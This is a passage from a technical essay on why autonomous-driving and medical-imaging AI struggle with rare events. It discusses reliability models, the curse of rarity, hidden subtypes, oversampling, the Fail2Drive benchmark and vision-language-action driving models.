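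A falling rate alone doesn't show how many different failures remain. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes a family of models that software engineers use for this problem. In these models, each fault causes failures at random, engineers try to fix it when it shows up, and the gaps between failures indicate how quickly the software is improving. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), Hong, Min and colleagues fitted three such models to two years of disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, adjusting for miles driven.

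The models differ most in their long-term predictions. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, the total number of failures levels off, so testing eventually finds nearly all of them. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the total grows without limit, while the rate falls in inverse proportion to time. Hong and colleagues compared the fits using AIC, a standard score for which lower is better. For Waymo, the scores were 2769.70 for Gompertz, 2770.60 for Weibull and 2769.78 for Musa-Okumoto, which is effectively a tie. For Cruise, Gompertz scored about four points lower than Musa-Okumoto, a modest advantage. Zoox's failure rate didn't fall at all. More than four million miles of records from four companies were not enough to determine whether the supply of failures was finite.

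Disengagements are also a poor proxy for dangerous surprises. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that their rate isn't a safety indicator, partly because drivers sometimes take over needlessly or fail to take over when they should. Disengagements are also far more frequent than serious accidents. Waymo reported one about every 12,000 miles in the data that Hong and colleagues used, so its record mostly covers common hazards and contains little about those that arise once in 100 million miles.

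*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found heavy tails in driving in a different quantity, the difference between a vehicle's actual acceleration and what a model predicted from the preceding moments. The data came from recordings of human drivers and automated cars, including Waymo's. A bell curve underestimated the frequency of differences beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. A power law came close to the observed frequency.

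A traffic simulator built on bell curves will therefore contain far too few emergency stops. But this tail describes only how hard cars brake. Cars could brake violently much more often than a bell curve predicts even if they only ever did so for a dozen reasons.

A long list of hazards still seems likely, if only because ordinary things combine in so many ways. But none of these data can distinguish an exponent of $a=2$ from one of $a=1.1$, and the value of further testing depends heavily on which is closer to the truth. In his 2026 essay, Koopman wrote only that the tail "might be" too heavy for companies to catch enough rare events.

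### Broad fixes and failed fixes

The formula assumes that each fix covers one kind of surprise, but retraining a learned model can cover several. A detector retrained on people in yellow raincoats, for instance, may also get better at detecting people in yellow vests.

Suppose each fix covers $m$ kinds that are about equally rare. Engineers then fix all $m$ once the fleet meets any one of them, so the chance that a given kind remains unfixed after $T$ miles drops from $e^{-r_iT}$ to $e^{-m r_iT}$. The rate of new surprises becomes $U(mT)$, as if the fleet had driven $m$ times as far.

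For Koopman's system with 100,000 kinds, fixes that each cover ten kinds would raise the distance between surprises after a billion miles to only 1.1 million miles, and fixes that each cover 100 would raise it to 2.7 million. If each fix covered 1,000 kinds, the system would behave just like the one with 100 kinds, and the ceiling would disappear. Under a power law with $a=1.1$, however, even fixes that each cover 1,000 kinds wouldn't quite halve the rate. Koopman accepts part of this argument in his 2018 abstract, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, where he says that engineers can generalise from road data to whole classes of unusual situation and that this will help.

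Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is trying to fix whole classes of failure at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that the tail of rare cases is huge but that software can list them by grouping failures into named classes. Their tool, Meteor, starts from a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that a detector relied on seeing a person's head, torso and legs, and so gave too little weight to people who were partly hidden. Meteor then searches Mobileye's recordings for similar scenes, such as people whose feet are behind a car bonnet. If the detector does much worse on those scenes than on average, the tool accepts the explanation and adds the scenes to the training data. It can also generate artificial video when there are too few real examples.

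A fix like that might cover people behind barriers, people in long coats and people at the edge of the image, so the approach is sensible. But Mobileye is promoting its own product, and the essay doesn't report how often Meteor still finds a new class, which would test the essay's central claim. Meteor also starts from failures on recorded data, so it can help with a hazard that nobody has recorded only if that hazard falls into a class it has already found.

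Sometimes the obvious class of cases to record is the wrong one. *Coverage Driven Metrics* describes a test vehicle in Australia that misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. More recordings of deer and cattle would probably not have exposed that assumption.

Koopman reports that retraining on an edge case sometimes doesn't fix it, and suspects that this happens more often with end-to-end models. If each sighting leads to a successful fix only with probability $q$, the rate of dangerous surprises becomes $U(qT)$. Fixes that work half the time therefore leave the same rate as fully reliable fixes would after half the exposure. More exposure may help even less when one example isn't enough to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, calculate that noise from common scenes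 can halve the exponent in the power law. With $a=1.25$, halving the error would then take about 1,000 times as much data instead of 32 times.

Meanwhile, new kinds of hazard keep appearing. Cities change their roads, people buy new types of vehicle, companies expand to new places, and a software update can break something that used to work. Suppose one new kind appears for every 10 million miles the fleet drives. Once the fleet has met all the old kinds, it can't find new ones any faster than they appear, so the rate of new surprises settles at one every 10 million miles, and further driving doesn't lower it. But most of these changes happen regardless of how far the fleet drives, so a larger fleet meets fewer new surprises per mile, though not fewer per month.

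### How a larger fleet changes the picture

A large fleet can routinely encounter events that almost no human driver will ever see. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars on the road in August 2026 (Small, 2026, *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*). The table uses an illustrative round figure of 1,000 miles a week for each car.

| Cars in the fleet | Time between events that arise every 4 million miles | Time between events that arise every 100 million miles |
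|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 years | 1,900 years |
| 100 | 40 weeks | 19 years |
| 4,000 | 1 week | 25 weeks |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 week |

The risk per mile is the same in every row. A company with 100 cars could reasonably give low priority to a problem that comes up every 4 million miles, but with 4,000 cars it would face that problem every week. Waymo has reported more than 200 million miles, so its cars should already have met a once-in-100-million-mile event about twice.

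A large fleet also finds hazards sooner, which partly makes up for this. Under the power law, the number of kinds of hazard a fleet has met grows as $T^{1/a}$, where $T$ is its total mileage. If that mileage doubles every year and $a=2$, the number of new kinds met per mile falls by 29% a year, but the number met each year rises by 41%. With $a=1.1$, the rate per mile falls by only 6% and the yearly number rises by 88%. A company can therefore truthfully report that its cars are getting safer per mile while the public sees more strange incidents every year.

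All of this assumes that each car meets surprises independently, but some rare events affect much of a fleet at once. According to Small, after more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront on the Fourth of July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck for over three hours. The previous December, a power cut in the city had stalled hundreds of Waymo's cars, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists other events that many cars would face at once, including blizzards, wildfires, clock changes and Halloween costumes.

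Such events undermine the strategy of fixing each kind of surprise after it first appears. When surprises come one at a time, engineers may have weeks to fix a problem before it recurs, but in a power cut, hundreds of cars can fail in the same way before anyone has diagnosed the first failure.

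## Why rare examples teach a model so little

A model can fail to learn from a rare case even when the case has been recorded, as CenterPoint's near-zero score for strollers shows. This is partly because of how training software uses each example.

At each training step, the software draws a small random batch of examples, averages the gradient over the batch and adjusts the weights accordingly, because computing the average loss over the whole training set would take too long. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous event and each batch holds 1,024 examples. The event then appears in about one batch in 977. In that batch it is one of 1,024 terms in the average, and the other 976 batches change the weights without any information about it.

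### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng call this problem the curse of rarity, and they analysed it with a simple model. Let $A$ be the ordinary examples, $B$ the rare informative ones, and $\rho$ the share of all examples that belong to $B$. Let $X$ be the gradient on a random example, treated as a single number. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary examples push the weights in directions that cancel out on average, so that only $B$ has a net effect:

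$$\mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbb{1}_A]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[X\,\mathbb{1}_B]\neq 0 .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_B$ equals 1 for an example in $B$ and 0 for any other. There are then two ways to estimate the useful direction from $n$ random examples:

$$\mu_1=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i,\qquad \mu_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(X_i).$$

The first averages everything, while the second sets the gradient of every ordinary example to zero. Both are right on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how much an estimate jumps around from one batch to the next. Liu and Feng proved that the second never has the higher variance, and that under one further assumption

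$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_2)\le \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_1).$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million, ignoring the ordinary examples cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million. Suppose all gradients are about the same size and an engineer wants to estimate the useful one to within 10%. If the engineer includes the ordinary examples, this takes about 100 trillion random examples. Ignoring them reduces the requirement to about 100 informative examples, but finding those still means collecting and searching through about 100 million random ones.

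The further assumption is that

$$\mathbb{E}[X^2\,\mathbb{1}_B]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2],$$

so the squared gradient must be equally large, on average, for rare and ordinary examples. Liu and Feng consider this plausible early in training, when the weights are still close to random. It fails later on. Once a model handles ordinary driving well, its gradients there are small, while the rare examples it gets wrong still produce large ones. If those are 100 times larger, ignoring the ordinary examples cuts the variance only about 100-fold. If they are 1,000 times larger, it merely halves it.

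The assumption that ordinary examples cancel out has the opposite weakness. It fails early in training, because the model is still learning from those examples how to follow a lane. The two assumptions therefore tend to hold at different stages, and the factor of a million is an extreme case. The signal from rare examples is still weak at both stages.

It is also hard to decide which examples belong in $B$. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because a model also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash. The uneventful part of a recording that ends in a crash may contain no useful information.

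### Rarity and dimensionality

Liu and Feng distinguish their problem from the curse of dimensionality, an older problem named by the mathematician Richard Bellman, in which the number of combinations to cover grows exponentially with the number of variables. Trying ten values of each variable takes 1,000 trials for three variables and 10 billion for ten, and a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 variables. Deep learning copes with this fairly well because a network can learn to compress an image into a much shorter list of numbers that matter for the task.

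Rarity can be a problem even when the data has only one variable. If a warning light comes on during one trip in a million, it takes about a million trips to see it come on once.

Dangerous events are rare and involve many variables, and each of these problems blocks the usual remedy for the other. The usual remedy for rarity is importance sampling, in which engineers simulate dangerous events much more often than they really happen, then give each result a smaller weight to correct for this. The corrections multiply across variables. If each one inflates the variance by a factor of 1.5, ten variables inflate it about 58 times and 100 variables about $4\times10^{17}$ times. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods work only for short scenes with few other vehicles. Deep learning can handle the many variables of a long, busy scene, but it needs plenty of informative examples,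 and rare events provide few.

### Common and rare classes on the road

Researchers who study rare objects in nuScenes usually divide its 18 classes into three groups by how common they are. The table shows the average scores of several detectors on each group, out of 100, from *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) and *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare |
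|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Laser | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| FOMO-3D | Laser and cameras | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D | Cameras | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D with a larger image model | Cameras | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |

The best of these detectors still scores almost three times as high on common classes as on rare ones. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) lists CenterPoint's scores on Argoverse 2, another public collection of driving recordings, as 67.6 for ordinary vehicles and 0.5 for both strollers and wheelchairs.

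Rare objects can also be hard to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. In *GA-EIRFS*, Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues (2026) counted the laser points that fall on each kind of object in nuScenes. Bicycles and trailers are both uncommon, but a bicycle receives about 17 points on average and a trailer 240. Vo and colleagues note that debris may be a ladder or fallen cargo, so one example reveals little about the next. They also note that police officers and construction workers may wear the same reflective vests.

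An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that the shortage of examples still matters a great deal. FOMO-3D gets much of its knowledge of rare objects from OWLv2, an image detector trained on more than 10 billion images and captions from the internet. Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, in which rare classes are about as scarce as in nuScenes. The score on rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score on common classes stayed at about 80. The two image detectors also differ in design, so the extra data may not account for the whole drop.

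### Averages that hide a dangerous subtype

Labels in road data at least show which classes are rare, but medical labels are often too coarse for that. "Lung cancer", for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. A model can do well on the label as a whole and badly on one subtype, and nobody will notice until somebody labels the subtypes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

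The most worrying example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The researchers examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax (the chance that it scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it) was 0.87. After a radiologist sorted the test images by whether the patient had a drain, the AUROC was 0.94 for those with one and only 0.77 for those without.

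The model had apparently learned to identify pneumothorax by the presence of a chest drain. Patients who already have a drain are usually out of danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. But 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the model's average performance mostly reflected results on patients who no longer needed the diagnosis.

A model can detect a rare subtype better than a common one. In a collection of limb X-rays, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, but the model's AUROC for it was 0.98, presumably because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43%, but the AUROC was 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and many cases were missing from the original labels.

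Later tests have found similar gaps. Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, trained a model to recognise suspicious patches on mammograms. It caught 92.7% of them overall but only 81.0% of those with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for unlabelled subtypes. They trained a model to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, then used software to sort the 22,281 test images into 15 groups of similar images. The share of enlarged hearts that the model found ranged from 39% to 60% across groups based on recorded details such as age, sex or the angle of the X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 automatic groups.

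Some of that wider range comes from the method. The software grouped the images partly by the model's predictions, so if a group consists mostly of images in which the model detected no enlarged heart, the model will have missed most of the enlarged hearts in that group. The groups can still be useful. The model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in a group with an unusually large share of heavy men, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors should check such patients themselves.

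Not every rare subtype shows a gap. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, pooled studies of research models that look for bleeding in the skull. The models caught 89.0% of all bleeds but only 74.9% of epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the membrane around the brain. In October 2026, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reported 89.4% for epidural bleeds. The 95% confidence intervals for epidural bleeds are 58.8% to 90.9% in the older analysis and 68.0% to 97.1% in the newer one, so the gap may not be real.

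*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between an AI system and the first human reader across groups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density. But rarity makes weaknesses harder to measure as well as to fix, and a few of the groups contained too few cancers for a firm conclusion.

An unusual group may also get more false alarms rather than more missed cancers. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) followed 24,427 women whose mammograms were analyzed by a commercial system. It caught about 90% of cancers whether or not a woman had had breast surgery or carried a metal clip from a biopsy. But it wrongly gave its highest risk rating to about 6% of the women with surgery or a clip, compared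 with 2.7% of the others.

### Memorising single examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a model should fit even an example that is the only one of its kind. He modelled data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different types of vehicle, with a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear in the training data exactly once. A model has to fit that single example to label later members of the subpopulation correctly, even though nothing else in the data supports it.

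Ignoring single examples can cause many errors. By the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate, kinds that appear exactly once in $n$ examples make up about $2N_2/n$ of future cases, where $N_2$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. Suppose a training set of a million images contains 50,000 kinds that appear exactly twice. About 10% of future images will then belong to kinds that appeared once, and a model that treats single examples as noise may get most of those images wrong.

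Some examples that appear only once are anomalies or have the wrong label, and memorising them is useless. But nothing in the data distinguishes them from the useful ones, so in Feldman's analysis the most accurate models memorise both. Limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, therefore tends to reduce performance most on rare groups.

Feldman's argument depends on later members of a subpopulation resembling the one in the training data. That may be reasonable for neatly framed photographs, but road scenes vary more. A stroller scanned by a laser from the side at 10 metres produces very different data from one scanned head-on at 40 metres, so memorising the first may not help a model much with the second.

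### Frequency in web-scale data

Models like OWLv2 work around the shortage by learning from the internet, but some things are rare there too. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao et al., 2024) counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the training data of models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. A model's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the concept's frequency. If each tenfold increase in examples added ten percentage points, going from 50% to 90% accuracy would take 10,000 times as many examples.

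Later work extended this to combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the separate frequencies of two objects predict how well CLIP handles images that contain both. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that how often two concepts appear together also matters. It measured association by how much more often two concepts occur together than chance would predict. On artificial test images, CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. A model may therefore have seen thousands of brooms and still do worse on a broom in an unusual setting.

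This is good evidence that frequency matters even at a very large scale, though other causes may explain some of the correlation. For example, things that people photograph often may also be easier to recognise.

### Showing rare examples more often

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which makes mistakes on rare classes count for more in the loss. Suppose the loss counts every stroller 1,000 times. A classifier that minimises this loss multiplies the odds of "stroller" by 1,000, so an object with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a stroller now gets a probability of about 50%. The classifier will find more strollers, but it will also report strollers that aren't there. Engineers can divide the odds by 1,000 afterwards to reduce these false alarms, but this also removes many of the extra detections.

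*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses events outnumbered by ordinary cases more than 10,000 to one. At that ratio, even if a detector catches 99% of the events and raises a false alarm in only 1% of ordinary cases, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. In the paper's method, one model discards clearly safe cases, a second sorts the harder ones that remain, and a last round of training uses only episodes that ended in a dangerous event. The paper reports fewer misses and false alarms than with standard methods, but its only tests were on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated walking robot.

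Oversampling shows the model rare examples more often without changing the loss. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on nuScenes with two detectors. Choosing recordings by class frequency alone didn't improve the overall score. They then gave extra weight to rare classes that are also hard for a laser scanner to see. This raised the average score by 0.9 points over four training runs, and in one of them the score for bicycles rose from 30.6 to 35.9. The scores for cars and pedestrians didn't fall.

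On KITTI, a smaller driving dataset, the same method slightly lowered the average score for cyclists, the rarest class. KITTI's training data contain only 734 cyclists, and repeating them many times adds no new ones. The detector may therefore have overfitted, learning those particular cyclists instead of cyclists in general. Repeating a recording also repeats all the cars in it.

Oversampling seems to work better with web-scale data. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) trained a CLIP-style model on data selected to favour rare concepts. The model did better than the standard version on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones, with half as many training samples. A likely reason is that even a concept that is rare among 400 million images can have hundreds of different examples.

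Another approach is to train for the worst-off group instead of the average. Bissoto and colleagues tried this on a group of X-rays in which pacemakers were common, and accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They tested it on only 200 labelled images, so the gain could easily be due to chance. An earlier paper, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested several such methods on patient data and found none that consistently beat ordinary training. These methods also need group labels, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, and hidden subtypes have no labels.

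### Finding or making more examples

Vo and colleagues tried drawing on an existing model instead of repeating examples. They trained SemLT3D, their camera-based detector, to represent objects in the same way as CLIP, which was trained on far more images of strollers than any driving dataset contains. SemLT3D scored 2.8 points higher than StreamPETR, the detector they started from, on rare classes and 6.0 points higher on medium ones, but 2.4 points lower on common ones. A larger image model brought the rare score to 20.8, but they didn't test StreamPETR with the same image model, so it isn't clear how much of that gain comes from their method.

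FOMO-3D improved accuracy on rare classes without reducing it on common ones, but it is too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings instead. This could help engineers find rare objects in data they already have and use them to train a faster detector.

Collecting new real examples is the most direct remedy. A company can send cars to record what is missing, as Waymo did with school buses in Austin. In medicine, the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes models that did worse on darker skin and uncommon skin diseases. Training them further on more diverse images narrowed the gap. Liu and Feng mention a Tesla proposal to find useful driving scenes by looking for moments when the human driver and the software disagree, but this would miss any hazard that both overlooked.

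Engineers can also generate artificial examples, as Mobileye does for the failures that Meteor finds. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes the company's simulator, Genario, which recreates a failure in snow, glare or darkness, or with the obstacle in a different place. Mobileye doesn't report how much this improves detection. In cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* presents generated scans as a possible remedy for the shortage of examples of rare subtypes.

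Varying the weather and the light is probably easy, because developers have plenty of real images of snow and glare to copy. A rare tumour is harder to simulate, because a generator trained on 20 scans of it may produce thousands of slight variations on those 20. Doctors would need more real scans to check whether the variations resemble tumours that occur in patients.

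## What driving models do in scenes they were not trained on

A car will eventually meet something that was not in its training examples, however many engineers collect or generate. Its model may still do the right thing if it has learned general concepts. A model with a workable concept of "obstacle" would avoid a hay bale as readily as a parked car, because both are in its way. A model that had learned only what parked cars look like might drive into the bale. The two models could get the same score when tested on familiar roads.

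### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it picks up a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. This can happen with roadworks in CARLA, the simulator that most researchers use to test driving models. In CARLA's standard roadworks scene, a large warning sign and traffic cones accompany the obstruction, and the car has to change lanes to get past. The rules "change lanes if something blocks the road" and "change lanes if there is a warning sign" give the same answer on every such training example, so they have the same average loss. Training may therefore settle on whichever cue is easier to detect.

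*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) distinguished between the two rules by removing parts of the scene. TransFuser++, a model that combines camera and lidar data, scored 33 out of 100 with the main warning sign and zero without it, although the roadworks still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, relied on the cones instead. Its score fell from 100 to zero when only the main warning sign remained. The X-ray model that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain had learned a similar shortcut.

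### Fail2Drive's paired routes

Most tests in the CARLA simulator reuse the kinds of scene that the models trained on, so a high score may reflect memorisation. Gerstenecker and colleagues released Fail2Drive in April 2026 to measure what happens when the scenes change. It contains 100 pairs of routes, which average about 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location, road layout and traffic, and they differ only in one unfamiliar element, such as an animal that crosses the road where a pedestrian normally would. The changes fall into 17 classes of scenario.

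The researchers ran seven learned models on every route three times. They also ran PDMLite-F2D, a hand-written planner with privileged access to the simulator's data. The table shows the share of routes each completed successfully.

| Model | Main input | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
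| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written) | Simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The hand-written planner's success rate barely fell, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. Its result shows that a car can complete the routes, but is little evidence of how hand-written rules would handle a scene that their programmers hadn't foreseen.

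To find out which changes did the damage, the researchers looked at the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined the success rate (SR) with CARLA's driving score (DS), which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR},$$

which is zero whenever a model never succeeds, however far along the route it gets.

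Models coped well with things they only had to ignore, such as roadworks in another lane, and the combined score fell by about 4% on average. It fell by 7.2% where the car had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar. This is decent evidence that the models generalise somewhat. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often reacted correctly to deer and zebras, apparently because long upright legs look a little like a person's. They were more likely to misclassify or ignore pigs and crocodiles.

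The score fell by 33.6% when the models had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 53.6% when the scene called for new behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

### Blocked roads and printed walls

In the blocked-road scenes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. The models had trained only on obstacles they could drive around. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%, more than any other model's, even though it received the exact position of every vehicle. TransFuser++ did better, but in one example it correctly detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. Better sensors alone would not have prevented either failure, because the models had not learned to stop when the road was blocked.

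Another set of scenes put a wall across the road. Four out of five walls carried a large picture of a road, and the rest were plain brick. All four models scored around 100 on the same stretch without a wall and zero with it. In one case SimLingo followed the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. This mistake is understandable in a camera-only model, but TransFuser++ also failed to react, even though it has lidar, which should detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

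SimLingo did particularly badly when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, colliding with them in 87% of cases. It can describe its actions in words, and in these scenes it often described following a car or cyclist that didn't exist.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. For the walls, the blocked roads and the pedestrians in the lane, the paired route has no hazard, so the drop in score also reflects the ordinary difficulty of handling one. The 100 pairs cover 17 classes, or about six pairs each, so results for a single class are rough. Some lost points reflect fairly harmless behaviour. When snow or stickers partly covered a stop sign, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of cases, but it had usually seen the sign and stopped too far back. These limitations do not explain why four models' scores fell to zero at a wall.

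Newer models do better on both familiar and changed routes, but the gap between the two is still large. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) lists BridgeDrive with success rates of 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on changed ones. In April, the best results from models with ordinary sensors were 79.3% and 61.1%. The failure rate has fallen by about three quarters on familiar routes but only about a third on changed ones.

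### Vision-language-action models

Many developers hope that broad pretraining will make up for what driving datasets lack. No driving dataset contains many hay bales, but a vision-language model is trained on images and text from across the internet, which probably include thousands. To build a vision-language-action model, developers train such a model further on driving so that it outputs a path for the car.

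*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits driving between two models. The first takes the front camera image, the car's recent speed and heading, and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". It generates a short description of the traffic and then a detailed instruction, such as to brake quickly and edge to the right before a stop sign. The second model takes the image and the instruction and predicts waypoints, the points the car should pass through. A conventional controller converts these into steering and speed.

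Both models learn from recordings of an expert driver. In the general form of this training, the software adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(A\mid o,\ell)\right],$$

where $A$ is the expert's next actions, $o$ is what the car observed, $\ell$ is the navigation command, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to those actions. This is an average over recorded driving, like the loss for a detector, so rare scenes have just as little weight. Any special advantage on them has to come from the pretraining or from richer labels.

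SteerVLA scored 90.7 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, against 85.9 for SimLingo, which is also a vision-language-action model. Its lead grew to 8.04 points on 11 kinds of scene that Gao and colleagues considered long-tail, such as accidents and roadworks. But these are standard CARLA scenes, familiar to models trained in CARLA even though they are unusual on real roads. The result is therefore evidence that SteerVLA handles difficult scenes better, but not that it handles new ones better. On real recordings from nuScenes, it did about as well as existing methods. It also took 2.51 seconds per decision on a single graphics processor, long enough for a car at 30 miles an hour to travel about 34 metres. Gao and colleagues had not yet tried to make it faster.

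Reasoning in words can also make driving worse. SimLingo normally generates language before it predicts a path. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on Bench2Drive with and without this step. Language improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6% and made no clear difference on the rest. They then trained a very small network, called a gate, that uses SimLingo's internal state to turn language generation on or off for each camera frame. Success rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, and the system ran 2.5 times as fast.

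Ling and colleagues tested whether language helps different models in roughly the same scenes, as it should if it supplies knowledge about difficult ones. They swapped gates between SimLingo and another model, CriticVLA. SimLingo got about half the usual benefit from CriticVLA's gate, while CriticVLA got almost none from SimLingo's. The value of explicit reasoning seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the scene.

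### Alpamayo and Waymo's unusual scenes

Nvidia's Alpamayo models also combine reasoning in words with path prediction. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them and six other models on WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of unusual real driving scenes. At each of 456 moments in these scenes, human raters had scored three possible paths for the car. A model scores high, on a scale up to 10, if its path is close to one the raters liked.

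Bao and colleagues trained two versions of each model, one on Waymo's original data and the other on the same data plus annotations for about 416,000 frames. The annotations marked the objects that mattered, where they were and how they should affect the driving.

| Model | Original data | With annotated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7.05 | 7.66 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 5.21 | 7.56 |
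| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 5.28 | 7.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.37 | 7.54 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 6.31 | 7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.24 | 7.33 |
| AutoVLA | 6.18 | 7.17 |

The average gain of 1.6 points is less impressive than it looks because some of the original versions could hardly plan a path at all. Cosmos-Reason2-2B's predicted positions were wrong by an average of 16 metres within the first second. For the Alpamayo models, the average error over five seconds fell from about 3.4 metres to just under 3, a smaller but more believable improvement. Linking the reasoning to places in the image seems to matter for Alpamayo-1.5, which scored only 7.10 when the annotations left those links out.

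The experiment mainly shows that models get better at unusual scenes when they train on many well-labelled unusual scenes. Pretraining probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The training and test scenes came from the same Waymo collection, and after training on the annotations, Cosmos-Reason2-2B almost matched Alpamayo-R1, which is five times its size and specialised for driving. Cosmos-Reason2-2B is a small model for robots and other physical machines, and it had not been adapted to driving before. Engineers would still have to find and label unusual scenes before training a model on them.

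### Edited photographs

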